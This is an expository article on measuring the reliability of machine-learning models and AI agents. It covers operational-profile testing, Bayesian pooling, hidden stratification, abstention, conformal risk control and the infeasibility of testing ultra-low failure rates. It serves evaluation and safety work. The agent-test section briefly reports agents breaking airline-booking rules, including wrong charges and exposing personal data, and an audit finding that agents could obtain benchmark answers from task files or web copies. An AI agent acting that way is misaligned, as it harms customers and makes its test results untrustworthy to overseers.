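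Ordinary testing gave an error rate of 1.8% for the same classifier. If the data represent actual use, as the method assumes, both figures estimate the same quantity, yet one is more than three times the other. The rule for empty cells may be partly responsible. If the classifier mislabels 90% of the points in an empty cell, the wrong label wins the vote and is treated as correct, so the method records a failure rate of 10%. In the hospital, the model would appear reliable on a type of bleed that was absent from the data and that it nearly always missed. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest paying people to label such regions, which first requires finding them.

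The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. For images, Zhao and colleagues used a neural network to compress each picture to 8 or 16 numbers, then assessed only the most heavily used cells. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they assessed 170,000 cells at 0.43 seconds each, which took about 20 hours. The estimated failure rate was 3.7%, and the test error was 2.4%. For CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, the estimated failure rate was 23.4% and the test error was 8.5%. The estimates include errors on slightly altered images, so they predict failures in use only if similar alterations occur there.

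*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle.

### Related tasks and uncertain priors

Language models do many kinds of work, and some kinds have few test results. HIP-LLM, which Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues introduced in November 2025, addresses this by grouping subdomains, such as two kinds of programming task, into domains, such as coding. The domains together make up the model's whole workload. Results in one subdomain inform estimates for the others in its domain, but not for those in other domains.

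Let θ be the probability of success in a subdomain where the model completed C of N tasks. HIP-LLM assumes

C ~ Binomial(N, θ)

θ ~ Beta(μν, (1 − μ)ν)

Here μ is the typical success rate in the domain, and ν measures how similar its subdomains are. This is partial pooling, as in HiBayES, and ν acts like a number of imaginary earlier tests. For known μ and ν, the estimate of θ is

(C + μν) / (N + ν)

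For example, if μ is 85% and ν is 60, the estimate is 82.5% for a subdomain with 15 successes in 20 tasks and 75.3% for one with 1,500 successes in 2,000 tasks.

In practice, μ and ν are unknown, so μ is given a Beta(a, b) prior and ν a gamma prior with parameters c and d. An ordinary Bayesian analysis requires a single value for each of these four parameters. HIP-LLM uses *imprecise priors*, which means the analyst gives a range for each parameter and the software repeats the calculation for many combinations of values. The range from the lowest result to the highest is called an envelope.

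In the simpler case of the portable scanners, suppose one expert expects a miss rate of 0.5% and another expects 5%, and they consider such opinions worth between 20 and 200 test scans. After 6 misses in 100 scans, the estimated miss rate ranges from 2.3% to 5.8%, depending on the prior. After 60 misses in 1,000, it would range only from 5.1% to 6.0%. A wide envelope therefore indicates that the conclusion still depends on opinion.

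The ranges for a and b need to be chosen carefully, because some combinations can give a prior mean that the assessor doesn't believe. In one of the paper's examples, an assessor believes that a model succeeds on 80% to 90% of reasoning tasks, and expresses this by setting a between 8 and 18 and b between 2 and 4. The prior mean is a/(a + b), so these ranges allow a mean as low as 67%, when a = 8 and b = 4.

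HIP-LLM then weights the subdomains by their share of use within each domain, and the domains by their share of all tasks. It uses the overall success probability to calculate the chance of completing the next n tasks without a failure, averaged over the remaining uncertainty in that probability. This averaging can noticeably change the result. For the portable scanners with a uniform prior, the chance of detecting all of the next 20 bleeds is 27%, but putting the average miss rate into (1 − p)^20 gives 24%.

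Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested four language models from 2024 and 2025 on two coding benchmarks and two reading benchmarks. GPT-4o answered 91% of the yes-or-no questions in BoolQ correctly but only 55% of the school reading questions in RACE-H. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% on BoolQ and 84% on RACE-H. The table gives the weighted sum of these scores for three patterns of use.

| Share of RACE-H questions | GPT-4o failure rate | Claude Sonnet 4.5 failure rate |
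|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 11% |
| 52% (as in the benchmarks) | 28% | 13% |
| 90% | 41% | 15% |

The two models are almost equally reliable for a user who mostly asks yes-or-no questions, but GPT-4o fails nearly three times as often as the other model for a user who mostly asks RACE-H questions. The paper's text ranks GPT-4o second of the four models overall, although the paper's reported accuracies put GPT-4o last, at about 68% when weighted by benchmark size.

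HIP-LLM clearly shows how much a conclusion depends on the prior, but the evidence that it gives more accurate estimates than other models is weaker. In a simulation with a true success rate of 58.6% and between 100 and 1,000 results per subdomain, its central estimates ranged from 57.4% to 58.2% when it had the correct usage weights. A simple Bayesian model with no pooling gave 57.8%, and HiBayES gave 57.5%. All three had 90% intervals more than five points wide, so the differences could easily be due to chance. When the weights were based on dataset size instead of actual use, the simple model's error rose from 0.8 to 1.3 points.

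### Weak groups that nobody has labelled

Reweighting works only for subdomains that someone has identified. In *hidden stratification*, a dataset contains distinct groups that its labels do not separate. A model can fail on one of these groups while its overall score remains high.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that detects collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) on chest X-rays. Its overall AUC was 0.87. AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to one without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A radiologist who reviewed the model's errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with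 a drain and 0.77 for those without.

About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected patients who had already been treated. A hospital that wants to detect new cases needs the score for patients without drains, whose condition can be fatal.

Besides the radiologist's review, another way to find hidden groups is to list the important groups in advance and label them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this for a hip-fracture model and found that it missed 1.9% of fractures overall but 10% of subtle ones. Both approaches take specialists' time and depend on what the specialists think of or notice.

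Automated slice discovery uses software to search for groups of cases on which a model performs poorly. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped the X-rays by the patterns the model had extracted from them, then compared the groups' error rates. In the collapsed-lung data, 17% of cases in the high-error group had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error group, so a person comparing the two would probably have noticed that the model did worse on cases without drains. The same technique did not separate the known poorly performing groups in a dataset of bone and joint X-rays.

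Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024), in *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, tested a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate. Their method, AFISP, uses 91 patient and hospital characteristics to find the part of the test data where the model performs worst, then derives short rules that describe the patients in it. Across 60,998 hospital stays the AUC was 0.986, but for 562 patients with both anaemia and nonspecific lung disease it was 0.81. Nine of the 13 weak groups AFISP found were defined by a combination of characteristics, so checking one characteristic at a time would have missed them. Adding training data from the weakest group removed most of its performance gap.

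AFISP can still miss weak groups. In 50 simulations with one planted weak group, it found the group about 83% of the time, while a slower exhaustive search found it about 95% of the time. Neither method can find a group that is absent from the data.

### False alarms from searching many groups

A model that is equally reliable everywhere can appear weak in some groups by chance. Suppose it misses 1% of bleeds in every group, and the hospital checks 40 separate groups of 50 bleeds each. Each group has a 1.4% chance of showing three or more misses, which is a miss rate of at least 6%. The chance that at least one of the 40 groups does so is 43%.

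Automated searches check far more groups than this. The exhaustive search that Subbaswamy and colleagues used for comparison examined 34,716 combinations of characteristics. At the usual 5% significance level, it could raise about 1,700 false alarms even if the model had no weak groups.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of groups tested. Subbaswamy and colleagues used a less strict version, Holm-Bonferroni, which sorts the p-values of the m groups from smallest to largest. It compares the first with 0.05/m, the second with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%.

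The strength of the evidence about portable scanners depends on how many groups were examined. If all 11 misses had fallen at random among the 1,100 scans, the chance of six or more landing among the 100 portable ones would be about 1 in 6,500. That is strong evidence if the hospital suspected portable scanners before the test, and it would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 40 groups. But if the finding came from a search of 34,716 groups, about five results this extreme could arise by chance.

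Researchers can also compare the discovered groups with random ones. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, grouped X-rays by the balance of coarse and fine detail in the image. They then made random groups of the same sizes, with the same proportions of healthy and ill patients. AUC varied more between the discovered groups than between the random ones, in some cases nearly twice as much. Grouping by image detail therefore helped to locate errors, but the random groups still showed more than half as much variation as the discovered ones.

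Strict corrections can also miss a real weakness in a small group. In safety work, it makes sense to treat the results of a search as suspicions and test the worst groups on new patients. The new data also give a fairer estimate of the failure rate, because a group often stands out in a search through both a real weakness and bad luck.

### The same model at other hospitals

US hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its performance can vary widely between sites. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, independent evaluations of the first version found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that several of Epic's models, including the sepsis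 model, performed worse and less consistently in outside studies than in Epic's own figures.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that this version learns from each hospital's own data, whereas the first used the same fixed coefficients everywhere. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* followed 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. The results still varied considerably between institutions, and many of the alerts were false. The study advises each hospital to validate the model locally.

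A change in patient population can affect one kind of error and leave another almost unchanged. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reviewed six studies, all of which found lower performance on outside data. One model detected about 85% of positive cases both in its original tests and in a new group of older trauma patients, but its false alarm rate among patients without the condition rose from 6% to 30%.

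### What reweighting can correct

Performance varies between hospitals partly because their patients differ. Subbaswamy and colleagues cite an analysis that found the Epic model performed worse in populations with more sepsis, cancer and additional illnesses. If a test set records such characteristics, an analyst can reweight its results to match a new hospital's patients. This is valid only if the failure probability within each patient group is the same at the new hospital as in the test set.

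*Tutorial* (Saria and Subbaswamy, 2019) describes several ways the setting where a model is used can differ from the one where it was developed. Covariate shift is a change in the inputs while the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same. Label shift is a change in how often each correct answer occurs. Policy shift is a change in the human decisions that produce the data, such as doctors' decisions about when to order a scan. The table shows what reweighting can do about each.

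| Change at the new hospital | Can reweighting correct the estimate? |
|---|---|
| More portable scans, otherwise similar patients | Yes, using the new share of portable scans |
| Bleeds are rarer, but look the same | Yes; the miss rate per bleed stays the same, but more of the alerts are false |
| Portable scans come from stroke patients instead of accident victims | Only if the old test included both groups and recorded which was which |
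| Doctors scan patients earlier, when bleeds are fainter | Only if the old test included enough early scans and recorded their timing |
| A new type of scanner | No, because the old test has no failure rate for it |

When bleeds become rarer, the share of alerts that are false can rise sharply. Suppose the model detects 99% of bleeds and wrongly flags 10% of healthy scans. About 66% of its alerts are false if 5% of scans show a bleed, and about 91% are false if only 1% do.

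An analyst can at least calculate how much the new scanner could affect the overall miss rate. If the new scanner handles 5% of bleeds and the model misses 2.7% of the rest, the overall rate must lie between 2.6%, if the model misses none of the new scanner's bleeds, and 7.6%, if it misses all of them. Narrowing that range requires tests on the new scanner.

Finding the new weights can also be difficult, because hospital records often omit the scanner or the image quality. In *Beyond Metadata*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) estimate such characteristics from the image itself, using a small labelled sample to correct the estimated probabilities. Developers can also use these inferred groups to retrain a model. Accuracy in the worst group then rose from 67% to 79% for one training method on photographs of the retina, but fell from 78% to 75% for another on chest X-rays.

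The new hospital can test the model on its own patients to check whether the old miss rates apply. It should start with portable scans, because the old estimate for them rests on only 100 bleeds, and another 100 would be just as informative. If the hospital sees 20 bleeds a week and 40% of them are on portable scans, collecting 100 takes about three months.

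## Repeated runs, altered inputs and stated confidence

Dividing test results into subdomains shows which kinds of demand a model fails on, but not whether it would fail again on the same demand or whether its stated confidence gives any warning of failure. Both questions matter for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks through tools such as web browsers and databases.

### Success on every attempt

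Suppose Agent A has a 90% chance of success on every task, while Agent B always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth. A benchmark that runs each task once gives both agents a mean success rate of 90%, but running each task eight times would show that Agent B always fails on the same tasks.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a single attempt | 90% | 90% |
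| At least one success in eight attempts at the same task | almost 100% | 90% |
| Eight successes in eight attempts at the same task | 43% | 90% |
| Success on eight different tasks, one attempt each | 43% | 43% |

The *all-of-k* measure, also written pass^k, is the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over T tasks:

all-of-k = (1/T) Σ p_t^k

Here p_t is the agent's chance of success on task t. If the agent succeeded c times in n attempts, an unbiased estimate of p_t^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of groups of k attempts in which every attempt succeeded. For example, four successes in five attempts give 6 successful pairs out of 10, so the estimate for k = 2 is 60%. Squaring the observed 80% would give 64%, but this method overestimates p_t^2 on average. Five attempts are too few to estimate all-of-8 without further assumptions.

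All-of-k matters most when the same task recurs, as when many customers ask an airline's agent for the same kind of refund. The failure probability p is still needed, because the two agents do equally well over eight different tasks, and each would miss 10% of a hospital's bleeds.

The two agents need different remedies. Running Agent A three times and taking the majority result cuts its failure rate from 10% to 2.8%, but doing the same with Agent B leaves its failure rate unchanged. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) consider fixed failures like Agent B's much easier to manage in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, because testers can send those tasks to a person. That is true only if someone finds the failures, and repeating a task without knowing the right answer will never expose a failure that happens every time.

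### Four dimensions of agent behaviour

Rabanser and colleagues drew on safety practice in aviation, nuclear power and other industries to define twelve measures of an agent's behaviour, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

Consistency covers results, methods and costs. If p̂_t is the share of attempts at task t that succeeded, outcome consistency is

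C_out = (1/T) Σ (2p̂_t − 1)²

A task contributes 1 if all attempts agree and 0 if they split evenly. Over many attempts, Agent A would score 0.64 and Agent B would score 1. With only five attempts per task, the score overstates consistency, and an agent that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.20 instead of 0. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains an error in the February 2026 preprint. The original formula gave 0 to every task on which the attempts disagreed at all, so the preprint's consistency figures are not comparable with the corrected ones.

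Two further scores measure how similar the agent's actions are across attempts, one by the proportions of each action type and the other by the order of the actions. Resource consistency is exp(−CV), where CV is the standard deviation divided by the mean, averaged over cost, time and number of calls.

Robustness compares accuracy under altered conditions with accuracy under normal ones:

robustness = min(accuracy when altered / normal accuracy, 1)

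Rabanser and colleagues calculate this separately for injected faults such as timeouts, for changes in data formats and tool interfaces, and for rewordings that keep an instruction's meaning.

Predictability concerns the agent's stated confidence. *Calibration* is the agreement between confidence and results: among answers given with 80% confidence, about 80% should be right. To score it, testers sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence c̄_b and success rate ȳ_b in each bin b, and weight each gap by the bin's share of the answers:

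calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b/N) |ȳ_b − c̄_b|

*Discrimination* is the probability that a randomly chosen success had higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, which is the AUC of the agent's confidence. An agent that states 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell its successes from its failures. The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination. It is 1 minus the average of (c_i − y_i)², where c_i is the confidence on task i and y_i is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

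The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability that the agent breaks a rule and the average severity when it does. Rabanser and colleagues leave it out of their overall reliability score because averaging could hide rare but severe harm. The overall score is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score.

This average is not the probability of operating without failure, which is the classical definition of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the classical definition does not yet apply to general-purpose agents, because the demands on them have no fixed distribution and the field has not agreed on what counts as a failure. An airline or a hospital can specify both for its own use, so it can still estimate p directly.

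### What the tests found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used the 165 tasks of GAIA and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers and can change their bookings. They excluded another 24 airline tasks that had errors such as wrong answer keys. Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature 0 where the model supported it. GPT-4o wrote five rewordings of each task, with the typos and abbreviations that real users produce. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

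The tracker's scores for four of the models show that the measures change unevenly. Each cell lists the GAIA result, then the τ-bench result.

| Model (release) | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Robustness to rewording | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | 13% / 21% | 0.84 / 0.76 | 0.66 / 1.00 | 0.38 / 0.33 | 0.73 / 0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (April 2025) | 47% / 59% | 0.73 / 0.73 | 0.69 / 0.83 | 0.63 / 0.60 | 0.77 / 0.53 |
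| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 63% / 80% | 0.60 / 0.83 | 0.91 / 1.00 | 0.88 / 0.89 | 0.76 / 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) | 79% / 81% | 0.84 / 0.86 | 0.88 / 0.92 | 0.79 / 0.81 | 0.57 / 0.52 |

GPT-5.5's outcome consistency of 0.60 on GAIA means that its five attempts had mixed outcomes on between 42% and 63% of the tasks. Across all 15 agents, the types of action stayed fairly similar between attempts (0.77 to 0.90), but their order varied more (0.58 to 0.78). Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, so their attempts differ more.

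Rewording the questions reduced performance more than technical faults did. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on GAIA fell from 47% to about 32% when the questions were reworded, which gives a robustness score of 0.69. Twelve of the 15 agents scored at least 0.95 for robustness to faults, but the fault test was mild. It made 20% of tool calls fail, and the published code then retried each failed call up to three times, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. Only 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 2.1%, of calls would have returned an error to the agent.

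Calibration improved in recent models, but discrimination did not. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, calibration on GAIA rose from 0.63 to 0.79, while discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance.

Rule-breaking became much rarer. On τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64% of its runs (Princeton University, *Claude 3 Haiku* page), and GPT-5.5 did so in 6% (Princeton University, *GPT-5.5* page). Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. GPT-5.5's safety score of 0.96 sounds better than a broken rule in one of every 16 runs. GPT-4o judged the violations, so its mistakes affect these rates. The formula that converts GPT-4o's ratings to severity weights is lenient. Under GPT-4o's instructions, exposure of personal data is "high" severity, but the formula gives such ratings the medium weight of 0.5.

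### Does reliability lag behind accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. The trend continued in the models they added after the preprint. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 scored 80% for accuracy and 0.89 for reliability, compared with 60% and 0.81 for GPT-5.2, according to Princeton University's *GPT-5.2* page. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors, according to the tracker. The tracker has no results for models released after May 2026.

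Part of the lag comes from the scale of the reliability score. Averaged over both benchmarks, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, while reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87, because even a very weak agent scores high on it. The lag looks smaller when agents are compared by how far they fall short of a perfect score. From the lowest-scoring agent to the highest, that shortfall drops by 70% for accuracy and 58% for reliability. Accuracy and reliability also have a correlation of 0.92 across the 15 agents.

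The formula for outcome consistency ties its minimum to accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of accuracy. An agent with an accuracy of a must have an outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)², which is 0.64 at 90% accuracy and 0 at 50%. An agent that nearly always fails is also consistent, which is why Claude 3 Haiku matches Gemini 3.5 Flash's outcome consistency of 0.84 on GAIA.

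One way to remove this effect is to ask how much of the variation in results lies between tasks, as opposed to between attempts at the same task:

ρ = 1 − (1 − C_out) / (4a(1 − a))

This is the intra-question correlation from the analysis of repeated tests, before any correction for the small number of attempts. It is 0 for Agent A and 1 for Agent B, whatever their accuracy. On GAIA it is about 0.64 for Claude 3 Haiku, 0.57 for GPT-5.5 and 0.76 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.5 is nearly five times as accurate as Claude 3 Haiku, yet its failures are more scattered, so the claim holds for consistency in this case.

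The predictability score has a similar problem. An agent that always states 100% confidence gets a Brier score equal to its accuracy. Gemini 3.5 Flash's Brier scores are 0.80 and 0.82, and its accuracies are 79% and 81%. Its discrimination is also close to 0.5, so its results look very much like those of an agent that is nearly always certain. Errors in the answer key can therefore distort predictability badly. Gemini 2.5 Pro's predictability score rose from 0.56 on the full set of τ-bench airline tasks to 0.78 without the faulty ones, according to Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google. Its accuracy rose from 53% to 72%.

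The robustness ratio is not sensitive enough to new failures for safety-critical use. If rewording lowers accuracy from 99% to 98%, the ratio is 0.99, although the failure rate has doubled. The ratio can also stay at 1 when rewording makes the model fail five tasks it had passed and pass five others it had failed. A hospital that reran its 1,100 scans in a different export format would learn more by counting the bleeds that the model missed only in the new format.

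To the objection that a sufficiently accurate agent will be reliable anyway, Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is true at 100% accuracy, but that current agents are far from it and two equally accurate agents can fail in very different ways, as agents A and B do. Averaging the dimensions into one score is harder to defend, because a gain in one can offset a loss in another that matters more for the intended use. A brainstorming tool, for example, benefits from variety, and a hospital has little reason to care about the order of a model's steps if the model finds the bleed.

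The evidence is also limited. Five runs of 26 tasks provide much less information than 130 separate tasks. If an agent completed the same 21 of the 26 every time, the 95% interval for its success rate on similar tasks would be 61% to 93%. Rabanser and colleagues tested only one set of tools and instructions per benchmark, and other set-ups could give different results. On GAIA, an audit found that agents could get the answers from a task file or from copies of the benchmark on the web, and that they failed every spreadsheet task because a software component was missing. The final version fixes these faults. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) calls the earlier findings preliminary, which still seems fair.

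Image models provide separate evidence that one kind of reliability does not guarantee another. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, funded a Stanford project that evaluated more than 500 models for recognising animal species, classifying cancer in medical images and identifying land use from satellites. The researchers measured accuracy on familiar data, accuracy on slightly different data, detection of very different data, calibration, and resistance to deliberately altered images. Almost every change to training improved only one of the five. For example, adding edited copies of the training images affected accuracy on slightly different data but did not clearly improve calibration. Starting from a model already trained on other data improved several measures and raised the combined score by more than 10%, but slightly reduced accuracy on familiar data. A hospital that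 wants usable confidence scores therefore has to test them directly.

### Declining to answer

A model with useful confidence scores can *abstain*, which means handing a case to a person instead of deciding it. This lowers the number of errors but also the share of cases that the model handles. Suppose the hospital's model gives each scan a score for the likelihood of a bleed. It flags scans with high scores, clears those with low scores, and hands the ones in between to a radiologist. Widening the middle range might give these results:

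| Scans handed to a radiologist | Bleeds wrongly cleared, out of 1,100 | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 1.0% |
| 5% | 4 | 0.36% |
| 15% | 1 | 0.09% |

The gain depends on discrimination, which is how well the scores separate the model's misses from its correct readings. If the scores carried no information, handing 15% of scans to the radiologist would still leave about nine misses. The gain also depends on the radiologist reading those scans promptly and finding the bleeds.

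Calibration alone is not enough for this purpose, although it helps when someone has to choose a threshold in advance. Rabanser and colleagues measured how accuracy changed as agents dropped their least confident answers. On GAIA, most agents improved modestly. On τ-bench, most did no better than dropping answers at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed some ability to identify their failures.

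Good calibration on one kind of task may not carry over to another. GPT-5.5 was among the better-calibrated agents in these tests, but *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* reports that the model has difficulty distinguishing questions it can answer correctly from those it cannot.

AA-Omniscience, a factual knowledge test run by the firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often a model guesses when it should abstain. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. Google's models led the test overall in April 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.7* (2026).

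The hallucination rate leaves out the questions that the model answered correctly, so it is not a failure rate. The share of all questions answered wrongly is

(1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

Suppose two models both answer 60% of the questions correctly. The first has a hallucination rate of 60% and would give wrong answers to 24% of all questions, while the second has a rate of 5% and would give wrong answers to 2%. A user who cannot check the answers would be much safer with the second, although the two are equally accurate.

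### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

The hospital still has to decide how wide the middle range should be. *Conformal risk control*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses labelled examples to choose a threshold that keeps the average error at or below a target α. For missed bleeds, the hospital takes n scans with known bleeds and makes the threshold more cautious until the number of misses, m, satisfies

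(m + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 in the numerator allows for the possibility that the model misses the next bleed. The same method works for other losses between 0 and 1, such as the share of a scan's bleeds that the model misses, as long as a more cautious threshold never increases the loss.

With 1,100 bleeds and a target of 0.5%, the rule allows up to four misses, so the hospital could hand over 5% of its scans. The lowest target it could set is 1/1,101, or about 0.09%, which would allow no misses. The method doesn't assume anything about how the scores are distributed, and it works even if they are badly calibrated, though the hospital has to hand over more scans when the scores are poor.

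The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets and future patients, so one hospital's threshold may not meet the target. If many hospitals each used 1,100 bleeds and chose the loosest threshold that the rule allows, about 36% of them would have a true miss rate above 0.5%. A hospital that wants 95% confidence in its own threshold can use the upper confidence bound instead. It could then allow only one miss among the 1,100 bleeds, which in this example means handing over 15% of scans.

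Conformal risk control also assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that the calibration cases and the new case are equally likely to occur in any order. Independent draws from the same operational profile meet this condition. A new scanner or a change in the mix of patients can violate it.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers the average patient and not each group. Suppose one bleed in eleven appears on a portable scan, and the model wrongly clears 5.5% of those but none from fixed scanners. The overall miss rate is then 0.5%, the guaranteed limit. If portable scans later account for 40% of bleeds, the miss rate rises to 2.2%. A separate threshold for portable scans would protect against this change, but with only 100 bleeds to calibrate it, the hospital could not set a target below about 1%.

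## How much testing a very low failure rate requires

A 1% failure rate is high by the standards of safety engineering. Suppose the hospital wants a future model to clear scans with no radiologist involved, and requires a miss rate below 1 in 10,000. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n tests without a failure is about 3/n, so the model would have to detect about 30,000 bleeds without a miss. At 20 bleeds a week, collecting them would take 29 years.

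If the model misses any bleeds, the test has to be larger. To find its size, the hospital sets the chance of k or fewer failures to 5% and solves for n:

Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k

| Claim at 95% confidence | Demands needed with no failure | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
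| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |
| Below 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 6.3 million |

Before it starts testing, the hospital has to choose how many failures it will allow. Suppose it plans to test 30,000 bleeds, sees one miss, and then extends the test to 47,000. A model with a true miss rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, because it gets two chances to pass.

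A model also has to be much better than the target to be likely to pass. One that misses 1 bleed in 20,000 has half the miss rate the hospital allows, but it has only a 22% chance of detecting 30,000 bleeds in a row. To have a 90% chance, it would have to miss only about 1 in 280,000.

### Ten billion hours

In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing cannot demonstrate the reliability that flight software needs. Their main example is a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be no more than 10^-9, or one in a billion. If the failure rate is constant, the chance of a failure within t hours is 1 − e^(−t/μ), where μ is the mean time to failure. Setting t to 10 hours and the chance to 10^-9 gives

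μ = 10 / −ln(1 − 10^-9) ≈ 10^10 hours

If engineers run n copies at once and replace any that fail, the expected time until they have seen r failures is μ × r/n. For a single failure, this gives:

| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli add that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies. An estimate based on one failure is also very imprecise. Testers would have to run ten copies without failure for about 340,000 years to claim the required reliability with 95% confidence.

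The requirement is reasonable. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers a limit of 10^-9 failures per hour, which is ten times looser. A system that just meets that limit would still have about a 10% chance of causing at least one catastrophic failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, and an aircraft has many such systems.

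They reach a similar conclusion about testing by a Bayesian route. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the probability that a program runs for another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has only a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without failure. To establish a 50% chance of a billion hours without failure, testers must first observe a billion hours without failure.

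### Why repairing faults does not shorten the wait

Testers normally repair faults as they find them, so the final program should be better than its test record suggests. A reliability growth model fits a curve to the falling failure rate and predicts the rate after the last repair. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which the failure probability of one program fell from 0.98 per input after the first repair to 0.00077 after the sixth. On a logarithmic scale the points lie roughly on a straight line, so each repair divided the failure probability by about four.

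Flight software that processes ten inputs a second handles 360,000 in a ten-hour flight, so its probability of failure per input must be no more than 2.8 × 10^-15. If the line continues that far, the program reaches this rate after 23 repairs. But testers can repair a fault only after it has caused a failure, and the 23rd fault would cause one about once in 10^14 inputs. At ten inputs a second, finding that fault alone would take 340,000 years. For the other programs in the experiment, the time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

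The calculation favors the growth model because it assumes that the same line holds at failure rates hundreds of billions of times lower than any in the data, and that every repair works.

Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a real command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, so the remaining faults take longer to find, and removing them improves reliability less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, which could make the program worse by any amount.

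Testers should be cautious about restarting the count after a repair. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes an earlier result for a tester who starts with a uniform prior and wants a 99% chance that the next 46 demands will all succeed. The tester needs 4,602 demands without a failure, or 9,229 in total if one fails, assuming the repair changed nothing. Restarting from zero would require at most 9,204 in total, so keeping the failure in the record is the stricter rule. It suits AI models because retraining a model to correct one error can change its behaviour on unrelated inputs.

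### Hundreds of millions of miles

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, developers would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles by 2016.

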